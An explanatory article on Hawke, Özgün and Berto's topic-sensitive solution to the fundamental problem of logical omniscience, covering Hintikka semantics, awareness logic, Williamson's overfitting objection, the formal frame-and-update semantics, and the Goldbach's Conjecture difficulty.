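# Hawke, Özgün and Berto on the fundamental problem of logical omniscience

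## What is the problem of logical omniscience, and which version does the paper address?

Logical omniscience is knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. Nobody is logically omniscient, but the standard formal models of knowledge in epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with knowledge and belief, imply that every agent is. The problem of logical omniscience is, roughly, how to describe what agents know without this implication. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (*Journal of Philosophical Logic*, online 2019, print 2020), Hawke, Özgün and Berto propose a solution to one version of the problem, which they take to be the basic one.

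### Hintikka's semantics

The standard model goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves a set S of worlds open. The agent knows a sentence φ exactly when φ is true at every world in S, and gaining information means shrinking S.

Both halves of omniscience follow. A logical truth is true at every possible world, so it is true at every world in S, and the agent knows it. If the agent knows φ, and φ entails ψ, then φ is true at every world in S, and ψ is true wherever φ is. So ψ is also true at every world in S, and the agent knows ψ. This holds however long the derivation from φ to ψ is, and whether or not anyone has ever found it. If mathematical truths hold at all possible worlds, as philosophers usually assume, every agent in the model also knows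 Fermat's Last Theorem. Berto (2024) points out in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting* that finding out that the theorem is true took a proof of over 130 pages.

Related formalisms have the same problem. Bayesian models, which represent belief by degrees of probability, standardly give every logical truth probability 1. Another option is to follow Rudolf Carnap in treating a sentence's content as the set of worlds where it is true, and to model a believer simply as a collection of such contents. This is too weak, because a person could believe "p and q" without believing p, since the two sentences generally have different contents. Adding all the consequences of what is in the collection fixes this but brings back omniscience.

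Defenders of these models can say that the models describe a perfectly rational agent, or what an ideal agent could infer from what it knows. That reading is coherent, but under it the models describe what agents could work out instead of what they know.

### The fundamental version

Hawke and colleagues think there are many problems of logical omniscience, one for each pairing of an attitude with a class of agents. Such a problem arises when it is unclear whether the attitude extends to all deductive consequences, when it is unclear which weaker closure principles (rules by which whoever knows certain things also knows certain others) hold instead, or when nobody knows how to build a formal system that yields the right principles. One can raise the problem for everyday belief, for reasoners with flawless logic but limited memory, for the commitments a person takes on by knowing something,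 or for what is knowable in principle from given evidence.

The version they call fundamental concerns arbitrary agents and knowledge itself. A solution may appeal only to what "she knows that φ" literally means and to features that any body of knowledge plausibly has. How much the agent can compute, how much she can hold in working memory and what she ought to believe are all beside the point. The problem has a static side and a dynamic side:

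- Static: if an agent knows φ₁, …, φₙ, what else must she know?
- Dynamic: how does her body of knowledge change when she comes to know φ?

Hawke, Özgün and Berto adopt Wesley Holliday's distinction between pure and deductive closure principles. Under a pure principle, a person cannot know the premise without knowing the conclusion. Under a deductive principle, she knows the conclusion provided she performs a competent inference. Only pure principles can answer the static question, because it concerns what an agent must know, and an arbitrary agent may perform no inferences at all. The authors also hold that knowledge is defeasible, so gaining one piece of knowledge can make an agent lose another. The dynamic question therefore does not reduce to the static one.

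### Two bounds and three rivals

Any solution has to fit between two limits. The Lower Bound is that the logic of knowledge is not trivial, meaning that some valid principles of the form "if she knows φ, she knows ψ" have different sentences for φ and ψ. For example, whoever knows that Jones and Smith are both late knows that Jones is late. The same holds for learning, since someone who learns that Jones is an expert lawyer learns that Jones is a lawyer.

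The Upper Bound is that knowledge does not extend to everything entailed by what one knows. A person can know the Peano axioms, a short list of principles about the natural numbers, without knowing their theorems. Even if those axioms entail Goldbach's Conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), people who have learned the axioms don't necessarily know the conjecture. This is still true if they learn the axioms as a single conjunction.

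Hintikka's semantics satisfies the Lower Bound but violates the Upper Bound. The opposite extreme is to model a body of knowledge as a set of sentences, so that the agent knows φ when φ is in the set. This satisfies the Upper Bound, since a set can contain the axioms without the theorems. But it can also contain "p and q" without p, so the Lower Bound fails. One could require the set to contain the conjuncts of every conjunction in it. Hawke and colleagues object that this restriction is either ad hoc or at odds with the leading idea that the contents of knowledge are as fine-grained as sentences.

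Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, combines the two models. An agent implicitly knows φ when φ is true at every world her information leaves open, as in Hintikka. She explicitly knows φ when she implicitly knows it and φ also belongs to the set of sentences she is aware of. Johan van Benthem later added an operation for realizing something, which puts a new sentence into the explicit set. An agent who explicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ" may not yet explicitly know ψ, but she does once she realizes that ψ. This suggests a way to dissolve the problem. On this view, implicit knowledge meets the Lower Bound, explicit knowledge meets the Upper Bound, and people who demand that one notion meet both are confusing what someone could know with what she does know.

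Hawke, Özgün and Berto argue against the view that a person's knowledge can be any set of sentences, using the example of Jones, who is horrendously late. If Smith does not know that Jones is late, then Smith does not know that Jones is horrendously late. Inference cannot explain this. If people had to infer "late" from "horrendously late", someone could know that Jones is horrendously late without yet having inferred that he is late, and no such person seems possible, however impaired we imagine them. The better explanation, they argue, is that knowing that Jones is horrendously late already includes knowing that he is late. So actual knowledge has more logical structure than the view allows.

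A defender of awareness logic has a partial answer. In the version that Hawke, Özgün and Berto call the closest to their own, an agent is aware of a sentence just when she is aware of all the atomic sentences in it, so anyone who explicitly knows "p and q" also explicitly knows p. But this result depends on how the sentences are written. If "Jones is horrendously late" and "Jones is late" are treated as two atomic sentences, awareness of one doesn't guarantee awareness of the other. To get that guarantee, the defender would have to read "Jones is horrendously late" as a hidden conjunction that includes "Jones is late".

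The other complaint is that implicit knowledge includes too much even as an account of what a person could come to know. Suppose Beth knows Theorem 1 because a trusted tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2 because a trusted and usually reliable professor mistakenly told her it was true. She then carefully works out that the two theorems are inconsistent. She reasonably wonders whether the tutor made a mistake, suspends belief in Theorem 1, and so no longer knows it. According to awareness logic, she implicitly knew all along that Theorem 2 is false, since this follows from Theorem 1. Yet her reasoning left her with less knowledge than before, without any lapse in rationality.

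More than one theory fits between the two bounds. Mark Jago's models, which add impossible worlds, also do, but Hawke, Özgün and Berto set them aside because the models describe moderately competent reasoners, whereas the fundamental problem concerns all reasoners.

### Thick propositions

The authors' own proposal starts from the thought that a set of worlds is too little to be the content of a sentence. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true at the same worlds, namely all of them. They differ in what they are about. Following Stephen Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014), Hawke and colleagues take the content of a sentence to be a thick proposition, a pair with two components:

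- an intension, the set of possible worlds at which the sentence is true;
- a topic, the subject matter the sentence is about.

One topic can be part of another, as arithmetic is part of mathematics, and topics can be merged into larger ones. Two sentences have the same content when they have the same intension and the same topic. The content of φ includes the content of ψ when φ not only entails ψ, meaning that ψ is true in every world where φ is true, but also has a topic that the topic of ψ is part of.

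Topic-transparency is the assumption that "not", "and" and "or" add no subject matter of their own. For example, "Snow is white" and "Snow is not white" are both about whether snow is white, and neither is about negation. The topic of "not φ" is the topic of φ, and the topic of both "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ" is the topics of φ and ψ merged.

The last ingredient is Yablo's principle of immanent closure, according to which knowing something includes knowing its parts. This principle explains the Lower Bound. "Jones and Smith are late" entails "Jones is late", and the topic of the second is part of the topic of the first, so nobody can know the first without knowing the second. The principle does not always cover the step from p to "p or q", even though that inference is just as elementary, because q may bring in a new topic, and then the content of "p or q" is not part of the content of p. Reports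 of what people say follow the same pattern. If Mary said that Smith and Jones are both on time, part of what she said is that Smith is on time. But in an example from Berto's 2024 article, someone who says that Midori is tall has not thereby said that Midori is tall or a footballer.

The Upper Bound holds because a consequence can introduce a topic that the premise lacks. If it introduces no new topic, the proposal counts the consequence as known, however hard it would be to derive. Hawke, Özgün and Berto explain some failures to combine separate pieces of knowledge differently, by proposing that an agent's knowledge is divided among several frames of mind.

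### Williamson's objection

All this assumes that the content of what people know is finer-grained than a set of worlds, a view called hyperintensionalism. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, denies it. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), he accuses hyperintensionalists of overfitting. A modeller who adds parameters until the curve passes through every data point will fit the errors along with the facts, and such a model tends to do badly on new data. The data for hyperintensionalism are mostly intuitions about examples, and Williamson thinks many of them are errors.

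The objection bears directly on the two bounds. If φ entails ψ, then φ and "φ and ψ" are true at exactly the same worlds. If contents are sets of worlds, the two have the same content, so whoever knows φ knows that φ and ψ. The Lower Bound's own example is that knowing a conjunction involves knowing its conjuncts, so that person also knows ψ. Someone who accepts both sets of worlds as contents and the conjunction principle therefore has to give up the Upper Bound. Williamson can't easily drop the conjunction principle, since Hawke, Özgün and Berto cite his 2000 book *Knowledge and Its Limits* in support of it. His remaining option is to call the intuition about axioms and theorems a mistake, or at least to hold that it concerns something other than content.

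"Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same prickly shrub. People will judge that John is certain that furze is furze and not certain that furze is gorse, though "furze is furze" and "furze is gorse" mean the same. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson traces such verdicts to our habit of ascribing beliefs on the basis of what people would say. This is a heuristic, a quick rule that works most of the time, but Saul Kripke's puzzles about belief show that it sometimes gives inconsistent results. Williamson calls the different ways of presenting a single content guises. In his account, differences between guises explain why a person may reason from one sentence and not from another, but they are not part of the semantics. They work like the correction terms that scientists apply to a simple model when it goes wrong in a known way.

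An advantage of the simple model is that sets of worlds have the same structure as the events of probability theory, so one framework can handle both logic and evidence. But Williamson concedes that the model "rides roughshod over the cognitive friction" between different representations of the same thing. The furze case suggests that adding topics alone would not solve this problem. If the two words are synonyms, the sentences presumably share a topic as well as an intension, so a thick proposition does not distinguish them either.

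Williamson criticised the appeal to topics directly in a public debate with Kit Fine, a leading hyperintensionalist, at Oxford on 3 March 2026. In Fine and Williamson (2026), *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*, Williamson takes the sentences "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" and "John is either guilty or not guilty". Both are logical truths, so on the possible-worlds view they express the same proposition. He argues that we are tempted to find two propositions, one about Mary and one about John, because we project a property of discourse onto what the discourse expresses. Fine answered that the first sentence can be made true by Mary's being guilty or by her not being guilty, that each of these facts is about Mary, and that the proposition can inherit its subject from them. Williamson doubted that talk of facts making sentences true extends much beyond simple cases, and asked what fact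 makes it true that there are no dragons. Hawke and colleagues leave open what topics are, so they do not depend on Fine's answer, but they cannot simply adopt it either.

### Berto's replies

In 2024 Berto replied that a model can also underfit, by staying simple at the cost of ignoring good data. The good data here are judgments about when two sentences say the same thing. "2 + 2 = 4", "3 + 3 = 6" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are all true at every world, but they say different things. Many philosophers hold that "Fido is a dog" and "Water is H₂O" are necessary too, but only the second is about water. Williamson's best-developed diagnosis is that people confuse a claim's truth with its helpfulness as an explanation, but it concerns sentences with "because", and Berto's examples contain none. Simpler grammar or more familiar words can't explain the difference either, since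 the numeral 2 is no more familiar than the numeral 3.

Hyperintensionalism requires only that some distinct contents are true at the same worlds, so its opponents have to explain away every example. Berto doubts that they will. People who commit a well-known fallacy of probability usually see the mistake once someone explains it, but it is hard to imagine an explanation that would persuade competent speakers that "2 + 2 = 4" and the sentence about triangles have the same content. Berto also suspects that if guises systematically explained all the examples, the theory of guises would become a theory of content under another name.

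In *Saying the Same Thing*, Berto (2025) argues that we can produce as many pairs of sentences as we like that are true at the same worlds but say different things. Guises don't help Williamson with these pairs, he argues, because they make no relevant cognitive difference. The 2024 article suggests why this matters. A speaker may understand and accept both "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" without hesitation, so there is no difference in her attitudes for guises to explain, yet she still hears the sentences as saying different things. Berto adds that this is no catastrophe for possible worlds semantics. Thick propositions, at least, still have a set of worlds as one of their two components.

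The argument matters for omniscience because if knowing is a direct relation to a set of worlds, nobody can have different attitudes to necessarily equivalent contents, as Berto and Levin Hornischer observe in their article *Cognitive synonymy*.

Judgments of same-saying are imperfect evidence, however, because they shift with context, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes. Two candidates who each say "I rejected the war" can count as having said the same thing in one conversation and different things in another, since each was talking about himself. The judgments can even depend on exact wording. If a broadcaster fined people for uttering certain words, "had she said the same thing, she would have been fined too" would be true only of someone who used those words. No plausible notion of content varies that much with context, so Berto has to show that the judgments about numbers and triangles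 track content and not whatever the conversation makes salient.

Williamson has just as much left to justify, by the standard he sets in Williamson, Berčić and colleagues' *Book Discussion* (2025). He says there that "there's quite a high bar to postulating a heuristic". One has to state the rule and make it plausible that people would rely on it because it is useful much of the time. His account of "because" includes such a rule, but his remark that aboutness belongs to discourse does not yet. Without one, Berto's bare pairs of sentences still count as evidence. On the other side, Fine admitted in the debate that finer-grained theories of content have not converged on a common framework. Hawke and colleagues require little more of topics than that they merge and that the logical connectives add nothing to them. As long as no theory settles in advance which topic a sentence has, Williamson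 can call the topic one more adjustable parameter.

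## How does the model decide what an agent knows?

Topics explain only some of the cases in which people fail to know what follows from their knowledge. Hawke and colleagues think that agents are not logically omniscient for several reasons that don't reduce to one another, and they build three into their model. A consequence can bring in a new topic, an agent's knowledge can be split between separate frames of mind, and new knowledge can destroy old knowledge. They start from examples, use these to decide which principles a logic of knowledge should or should not make valid, and then construct a formal system that gives those results.

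"Kφ" means that the agent knows φ. The conditional "φ ⊃ ψ" is false when φ is true and ψ is false, and true otherwise. "□φ" means that φ is a priori, which in the model means that φ is true at every possible world.

### New topics

William III, who was king of England in the 1690s, might have known that England could avoid war with France. If England could avoid war with France, it could avoid nuclear war with France. But William did not know that England could avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of anything nuclear and could not think about nuclear wars at all. The example comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). It is a counterexample to closure under strict implication:

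□(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kφ ⊃ Kψ)

Under this principle, if φ entails ψ a priori, anyone who knows φ knows ψ. The example also shows that people can fail to know logical truths, since William did not know that England either could or could not avoid nuclear war with France.

Hawke and colleagues also give an argument based on the subject matter of knowledge. Suppose that anyone who knows that Jane is friendly also knows, as part of that knowledge, that she is not both unfriendly and an admirer of Plutarch. Then knowing that Jane is friendly is partly knowing something about Plutarch. The same reasoning works for any name in place of "Plutarch", so everything anyone knows would be partly about everything, and it would make no sense to say that someone knows nothing about Plutarch.

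### Separate frames of mind

If topics were the whole explanation, closure under known implication would be valid:

K(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kφ ⊃ Kψ)

Suppose everything an agent knows forms a single thick proposition, with one intension and one topic. If that proposition includes both φ and φ ⊃ ψ, it entails ψ. Its topic also includes the topic of ψ, since ψ is part of the conditional. So she also knows ψ.

Yet the principle fails for Jones. He knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and he knows which of the two cities is further north, but he doesn't realise that Mary would have to go north to see Fred. Jones presumably understands every word of that conclusion, so a missing topic does not explain the failure. A popular explanation is that Jones knows each of these facts in a separate frame of mind and has not put them together. For Hawke and colleagues, putting them together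 means merging them into one piece of knowledge, which requires more than having them in mind at the same time.

This explanation could easily become circular. If the only evidence that Jones has separate frames of mind is his failure to draw the conclusion, then saying he has them just redescribes the failure. Hawke, Özgün and Berto cite some independent support from psychology: human memory is too large to search in full each time, and it seems to store information in partitions. But their logic doesn't determine where one frame ends and another begins.

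Frames can't replace topics either. Suppose contents were just sets of worlds and William knew in some frame that England could avoid war. England could then avoid nuclear war in every world left open in that frame, so William would also know that England could avoid nuclear war.

### Knowledge that new knowledge destroys

Hawke and colleagues reject what they call closure under merge, the principle that an agent who knows φ ⊃ ψ in one frame and φ in another will know ψ after merging them. This principle is a version of van Benthem's idea that knowledge extends to consequences when the agent actually performs the inference.

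Their main example is Mary's tax return. Mary filled it in with great care, and in one frame of mind she knows that it contains no mistake. In another, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake, and that if the return contains no mistake, the report is wrong. This is the one occasion when the accountant is wrong. But when Mary puts all this together, she does not come to know that the report is wrong. She reasonably wonders whether she was as careful as she thought, suspends her belief that the return is correct, and so no longer knows that it is.

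Hawke, Özgün and Berto also discuss Edward, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. Edward knows some chemistry, and knows in another frame that if the chemistry is right, a certain homeopathic medicine is too diluted to contain any active ingredient. His mother firmly believes in homeopathy. When he concludes that the medicine contains no active ingredient, he stops believing the chemistry.

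One could reply that Edward is just irrational. Or, if it was reasonable for him to trust his mother, one could say that he never knew the chemistry, since some epistemologists hold that nobody knows something while having justified beliefs that make it improbable. Mary's case answers the first reply, because she is perfectly rational, but it is less clear that it answers the second. She knows about the accountant's report in one frame while she supposedly knows in the other that the return is correct. Hawke, Özgün and Berto therefore need to hold that contrary evidence in one frame does not undermine knowledge in another until the agent combines the two frames.

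Another version of the example avoids this difficulty. Mary knows that her return is correct and only afterwards learns of the accountant's report. She then loses her knowledge, although nothing she believed beforehand counted against it. If "[q]" means "after the agent comes to know q", this is a counterexample to the principle Kp ⊃ [q]Kp, which standard dynamic epistemic logics accept for simple factual sentences. So the argument that one can lose knowledge by learning something new is stronger than the argument that one can lose it by merging what one already knows.

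Defeasibility alone doesn't solve the problem, because it only concerns how knowledge changes. An agent with a single frame and no gaps in the topics she grasps would be logically omniscient at every moment, no matter how much knowledge she lost from one moment to the next.

### The semantics

The model has a set of possible worlds, including the actual world, written @. It also has a set of topics and an operation ⊕ that merges two topics into one. A topic a is part of a topic b, written a ≤ b, when merging a into b leaves b unchanged. Each sentence φ has a topic t(φ) and an intension |φ|, which is the set of worlds where φ is true.

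Each frame of mind i has the same two components. Its intension v(i) is the set of worlds that the agent's knowledge in that frame leaves open, and its topic is t(i). The actual world always belongs to v(i), since people can only know truths. The central definition is then:

Kᵢφ is true if and only if t(φ) ≤ t(i) and v(i) ⊆ |φ|.

The agent knows φ in frame i when the topic of φ is part of the topic of i and φ is true at every world that i leaves open. She has finitely many frames, and she knows φ outright when she knows it in at least one of them.

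A model with only one world, @, is enough to represent William. Let p and q both be true at @, and let his only frame have the topic of p but not the topic of q. Because there are no other worlds, p entails q, and q is true at every world his frame leaves open. He knows p, but he doesn't know q, because his frame lacks q's topic.

Learning changes both components of a frame. When the agent adds a true sentence φ to frame i, the new topic of the frame is t(i) ⊕ t(φ), so she gains whatever topics φ has. An update function μ determines the new set of open worlds. It takes the old set P and the new information Q, and it must satisfy two constraints:

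P ∩ Q ⊆ μ(P, Q) ⊆ Q

The constraint on the right guarantees that learning succeeds, since no world where the new information is false stays open. The constraint on the left means the agent gets at most the old and new information combined. The actual world is in both P and Q, so it is also in μ(P, Q), and no update can give her false knowledge. Simpler systems require μ(P, Q) to equal P ∩ Q, so an update can only remove worlds. In this model, worlds she had ruled out can become open again, which is how she loses knowledge.

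An agent can also update one frame with another. Each frame has a symbol that works as a sentence, true at exactly the worlds the frame leaves open. Updating i with j, written [i : j], adds everything in j to i.

### A model with three worlds

Hawke and colleagues use one small model to show that closure under known implication fails and that merging does not always restore it. The model has three worlds and two frames, with v(i) = {@, w₁}, v(j) = v(p) = {@, w₂} and v(q) = {@}. Every sentence and both frames have the same topic, so topics do not affect the results.

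Hawke, Özgün and Berto leave the sentences uninterpreted, but Mary's tax return can serve as an example. Here p can be "the return contains no mistake" and q "the accountant has wrongly reported a mistake".

| World | What happens there | p | q | Open in i? | Open in j? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @ | No mistake, but the accountant reports one | true | true | yes | yes |
| w₁ | A mistake, which the accountant reports | false | false | yes | no |
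| w₂ | No mistake, and no report of one | true | false | no | yes |

In frame i Mary knows about the report, and in frame j she knows that the return is correct. She knows p ⊃ q in i, because it is false only at w₂, which i rules out. She knows p in j, because p is true at both worlds that j leaves open. She knows q in neither frame, because q is true only at @, and i leaves w₁ open while j leaves w₂ open.

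Now suppose she updates j with i. The two constraints leave only two possible results:

- If μ is intersection, the result is {@, w₂} ∩ {@, w₁} = {@}. The only open world is one where q is true, so she comes to know that the accountant is wrong.
- If μ(P, Q) = Q, the result is {@, w₁}. She does not come to know q. Both frames now leave open a world where the return contains a mistake, so she no longer knows p either.

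The second result matches what happens to Mary in the story. Updating i with j gives a similar choice. Intersection again yields knowledge of q, while μ(P, Q) = Q leaves {@, w₂} open in both frames. Mary then still knows that her return is correct but no longer knows that anyone reported a mistake. That would be an odd response from a careful taxpayer.

The function μ works on sets of worlds and doesn't represent reasons, so the accountant's reliability, which explains why Mary should change her mind, does not appear in the model. In the paper's countermodel to the principle that knowledge survives learning, for example, an agent knows p, then learns a sentence that is true at every world and so carries no information, and this reopens a world where p is false. The model shows that an agent can lose knowledge, but it doesn't predict when she will. Hawke, Özgün and Berto accept that their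 treatment of updates is coarse, since they only want a system that yields the right list of principles.

The model also can't represent an agent losing her knowledge of a necessary truth. If φ is true at every world, then v(i) ⊆ |φ| holds whatever happens to v(i), and updates never remove a topic from a frame. But in the paper's earlier example, Beth loses her knowledge of a mathematical theorem. To model this, one would have to add worlds where the theorem is false.

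### Which principles hold

Closure under known implication does hold within a single frame. If the agent knows φ ⊃ ψ in frame i, the topic of ψ is part of t(i). If she also knows φ there, then φ and φ ⊃ ψ are both true at every world in v(i), so ψ is too. She therefore knows ψ in i.

| Principle | Form | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | K(φ ∧ ψ) ⊃ Kφ | Yes |
| Closure under strict implication | □(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kφ ⊃ Kψ) | No: new topics |
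| A priori omniscience | □φ ⊃ Kφ | No: new topics |
| Addition | Kφ ⊃ K(φ ∨ ψ) | No: new topics |
| Closure under known implication | K(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kφ ⊃ Kψ) | No: separate frames |
| Closure within one frame | Kᵢ(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kᵢφ ⊃ Kᵢψ) | Yes |
| Closure under merge | Kᵢ(φ ⊃ ψ) ⊃ (Kⱼφ ⊃ [i : j]Kψ) | No: defeasibility |
| Monotonicity | Kp ⊃ [q]Kp | No: defeasibility |
| Success | [p]Kp | Yes |
| Consistency | Kp ⊃ [q]¬K¬p | Yes |

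Hawke and colleagues don't claim intuitive support for every row. They regard the failure of addition and the validity of closure within one frame as neither clear advantages nor clear disadvantages of the system.

In the last three rows, p and q stand only for simple factual sentences, because success fails for some complex ones. Suppose someone tells Jane, "It is raining and you don't know that it is." Jane can learn this, but once she has, the second half of the sentence is false, so she can't know that the sentence is true.

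### What updates add to the language

In standard dynamic epistemic logics, any sentence about what holds after an update has an equivalent that doesn't mention updates. Hawke and colleagues prove that this is not true of their basic language. They describe two one-world models in which the same update-free sentences are true. The merged topic of frames i and j includes the topic of p in only the first model, so the agent knows p after updating i with j in that model but not in the second. Without updates, the language can express whether a sentence's topic is part of a frame's topic, but it can't describe the merged topic of two frames. It also can't express, from the standpoint of another world, that a sentence is true at the actual world, which is a precondition for learning it.

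Hawke, Özgün and Berto fill these gaps with two new operators, one for comparing the contents of any two sentences and one for "actually". These operators let them prove completeness results, which show that their axioms suffice to derive every valid sentence. For updates, however, the results cover only the two extreme cases. In the maximal case, μ(P, Q) = P ∩ Q, the agent keeps all her old information and never loses knowledge of ordinary facts. In the minimal case, μ(P, Q) = Q, the updated frame rules out only what the new information rules out. Real learners in Mary's position presumably give up a few things and keep the rest, but the paper provides no axioms for such updates. Hawke, Özgün and Berto also assume in their proofs that "she knows that" adds no subject matter, which they admit is an idealization.

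Özgün and Berto developed a companion system for belief in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2021). In that system too, an agent's beliefs can change differently depending on which of two necessarily equivalent contents the agent learns.

### Yalcin's partitions

The closest rival treatment of topics is Seth Yalcin's article *Belief as Question-Sensitive* (2018). For Yalcin, a subject matter is a partition, which divides all the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells. The content of a belief is still a set of worlds, but an agent can explicitly believe a proposition only if it is a union of cells in some partition that her belief state is sensitive to. For example, Stalnaker's absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and has overlooked the chauffeur. His beliefs divide the worlds into those where the butler did it and those where the butler did not. "The chauffeur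 didn't do it" is true in some worlds in the second cell and false in others, so he has no explicit belief about it.

Hawke and colleagues raise two problems for this model. A necessary truth such as Cantor's theorem is true at every world, so it is the union of all the cells in any partition, and every agent believes it. The model also allows someone to believe a conjunction without believing its conjuncts. Suppose an agent's only partition separates the worlds where Mary arrived late and dishevelled from the rest. The agent can believe that Mary arrived late and dishevelled, but "Mary arrived late" is not a union of cells, so the agent does not believe it. Thick propositions avoid both results, because the topic is a separate component of content and the topic of a conjunction always includes the topics of its conjuncts. Yalcin recognises that partitions yield unwanted closure principles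 and suggests ways to deal with them.

In *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes*, Teague raises a different objection to accounts like Yalcin's, arguing that a version of the closure problem recurs for attitudes such as wondering. Hawke and colleagues' system has no operator for wondering, so it does not address that version either.

### Ignorance with and without grasp

In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) apply topics to ignorance. They replace separate frames with a single topic that represents everything the agent grasps. In their logic, an agent is ignorant whether φ if she does not grasp the topic of φ, or if her information leaves open both worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false. William's ignorance about nuclear war is of the first kind. In their model, he is not ignorant whether England can avoid war. But he is ignorant whether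 England can avoid war and either can or cannot avoid nuclear war, although the two sentences are logically equivalent.

Someone who falsely believes that Rome is not the capital of Italy must understand that claim, so Kubyshkina and Petrolo make grasping the topic a condition of this kind of ignorance.

They also restate the problem of omniscience as the claim that whoever is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of any of its consequences. Ordinary possible-worlds models of ignorance already avoid this, though for an uninteresting reason. Nobody in such a model is ignorant whether a contradiction is true, and a contradiction entails everything, including things the agent is ignorant of. But these models still imply that nobody is ignorant whether a logical truth is true. Adding topics, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo's system does, removes that implication only for agents who do not grasp the logical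 truth's topic.

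## Does grasping a topic give the agent too much knowledge?

In the model, William III does not know that England could avoid nuclear war because he cannot think about nuclear war. This explanation of ignorance does not apply to people who can think about the subject. If a frame of mind includes a sentence's topic, the agent knows the sentence in that frame unless the frame leaves open a world where the sentence is false. Critics argue that this puts understanding a question much too close to knowing the answer.

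### Closure under on-topic entailment

An entailment is on-topic when the conclusion's topic is part of the premise's topic. Suppose the agent knows φ in frame i, so that t(φ) ≤ t(i) and v(i) ⊆ |φ|. Suppose also that φ entails ψ on-topic, so that t(ψ) ≤ t(φ) and |φ| ⊆ |ψ|. Then:

t(ψ) ≤ t(φ) ≤ t(i)

v(i) ⊆ |φ| ⊆ |ψ|

These are the two conditions for knowing ψ in i, so the agent knows ψ there. The derivation doesn't require her to reason, and she would still know ψ if something in the frame other than φ supplied ψ's topic.

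Some results of this closure principle look odd but harmless. Anyone who knows that roses are red and violets are blue also knows that if roses are not red, violets are blue. Anyone who knows that roses are red also knows what "roses are red" expresses with a thousand negations in front of it. Hawke and colleagues accept both results and borrow an explanation from Stalnaker, who holds that when people seem not to know such things, they are ignorant about words. A beginning logic student knows that roses are red or violets are blue, but she doesn't know that a sentence of the form "¬p ⊃ q" can express this.

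Mathematics is a harder case because if the topic of the axioms of set theory includes the topic of every theorem, then whoever knows the conjunction of the axioms knows all of set theory. Hawke and colleagues reply that whether it includes them depends on what topics are. For example, "0 ≤ 1" entails "1 ≤ 2". If a topic is the set of things a sentence mentions, and both sentences mention only zero, the successor function and the ordering of numbers, then they have the same topic, but if a topic is more like the situation that makes a sentence true, as in Fine's theory, their topics differ.

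The proposal needs a theory on which the topic of a universal claim does not have to include the topics of all its instances. Hawke and colleagues find this plausible, though they call the issue murky. In their example, Jane is in the Netherlands, but Beth has no reason to think so. Beth believes that everyone in the Netherlands is cold but does not believe that Jane is cold. The example doesn't really test the claim about topics, because "Everyone in the Netherlands is cold" does not entail that Jane is cold. Beth could therefore lack the second belief even if the topic of the first included Jane.

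### Goldbach's Conjecture

A more serious problem arises even if the topics of axioms are small. Suppose Goldbach's Conjecture is true, and therefore true at every possible world. "Goldbach's Conjecture is true or it is not" is also true at every possible world, and it has the same topic as the conjecture, since "or" and "not" add no subject matter. The two sentences therefore express the same thick proposition, so anyone who knows the disjunction knows the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, then by the same reasoning anyone who knows the disjunction knows that the conjecture is false. Either way, mathematicians who know that the conjecture is true or false would already know which.

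Goldbach's conjecture was apparently still open in early December 2026. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, describes an AI proof of a weaker statement, in which the two numbers that sum to a given even number need only each have an odd number of prime factors. The report treats the original conjecture as unsolved, and Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 4 December, still calls it a conjecture. Even a proof would not remove the problem for the model, since people could understand the conjecture without having heard of the proof.

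Ignorance about words might explain why someone fails to recognise a complicated tautology. But Hawke and colleagues find it implausible that "Goldbach's Conjecture" expresses something easy to know, and they concede that their system needs refinement. They trace the result to five assumptions:

- Content consists only of an intension and a topic.
- One content is part of another exactly when the second entails the first and includes its topic.
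- Knowing something includes knowing its parts.
- The logical connectives add no topic.
- All a priori truths are true at the same worlds.

They suggest giving up either the second or the fifth. The second looks doubtful here, because saying that the conjecture is true or false is not partly saying that it is true. But they don't say what else parthood would require.

Giving up the fifth means adding impossible worlds. Let c be a world where Goldbach's Conjecture is false, and let "□" range only over possible worlds, which exclude c. A frame can have the conjecture's topic and leave open both @ and c. The disjunction is true at both worlds, so the agent knows it, but she doesn't know the conjecture, because it is false at c. Although c is mathematically impossible, "not", "and" and "or" work there as usual. Hawke and colleagues reserve judgment on which of the two repairs is better.

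### Knowing a conjunction part by part

Impossible worlds are a less attractive solution in a related case. Suppose Goldbach's Conjecture follows from the Peano axioms, and someone knows the conjunction of the axioms with "Goldbach's Conjecture is true or it is not". This conjunction entails the conjecture and includes its topic, so on their account she knows the conjecture. Blocking this result would require an impossible world where the axioms hold but one of their logical consequences fails. Hawke and colleagues fear that such cases would multiply until every set of sentences had its own world, as in the philosopher Graham Priest's models. Contents would then be as fine-grained as sentences, a view they rejected at the start.

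They turn instead to how people report knowledge of conjunctions. Jones has never put together what he knows about Mary, Fred and their two cities, yet we readily report all of it in one sentence joined by "and". So "she knows that φ and ψ" may report knowledge of φ in one frame and of ψ in another. One option is to call the sentence ambiguous, but Hawke and colleagues expect some readers to find this solution too easy.

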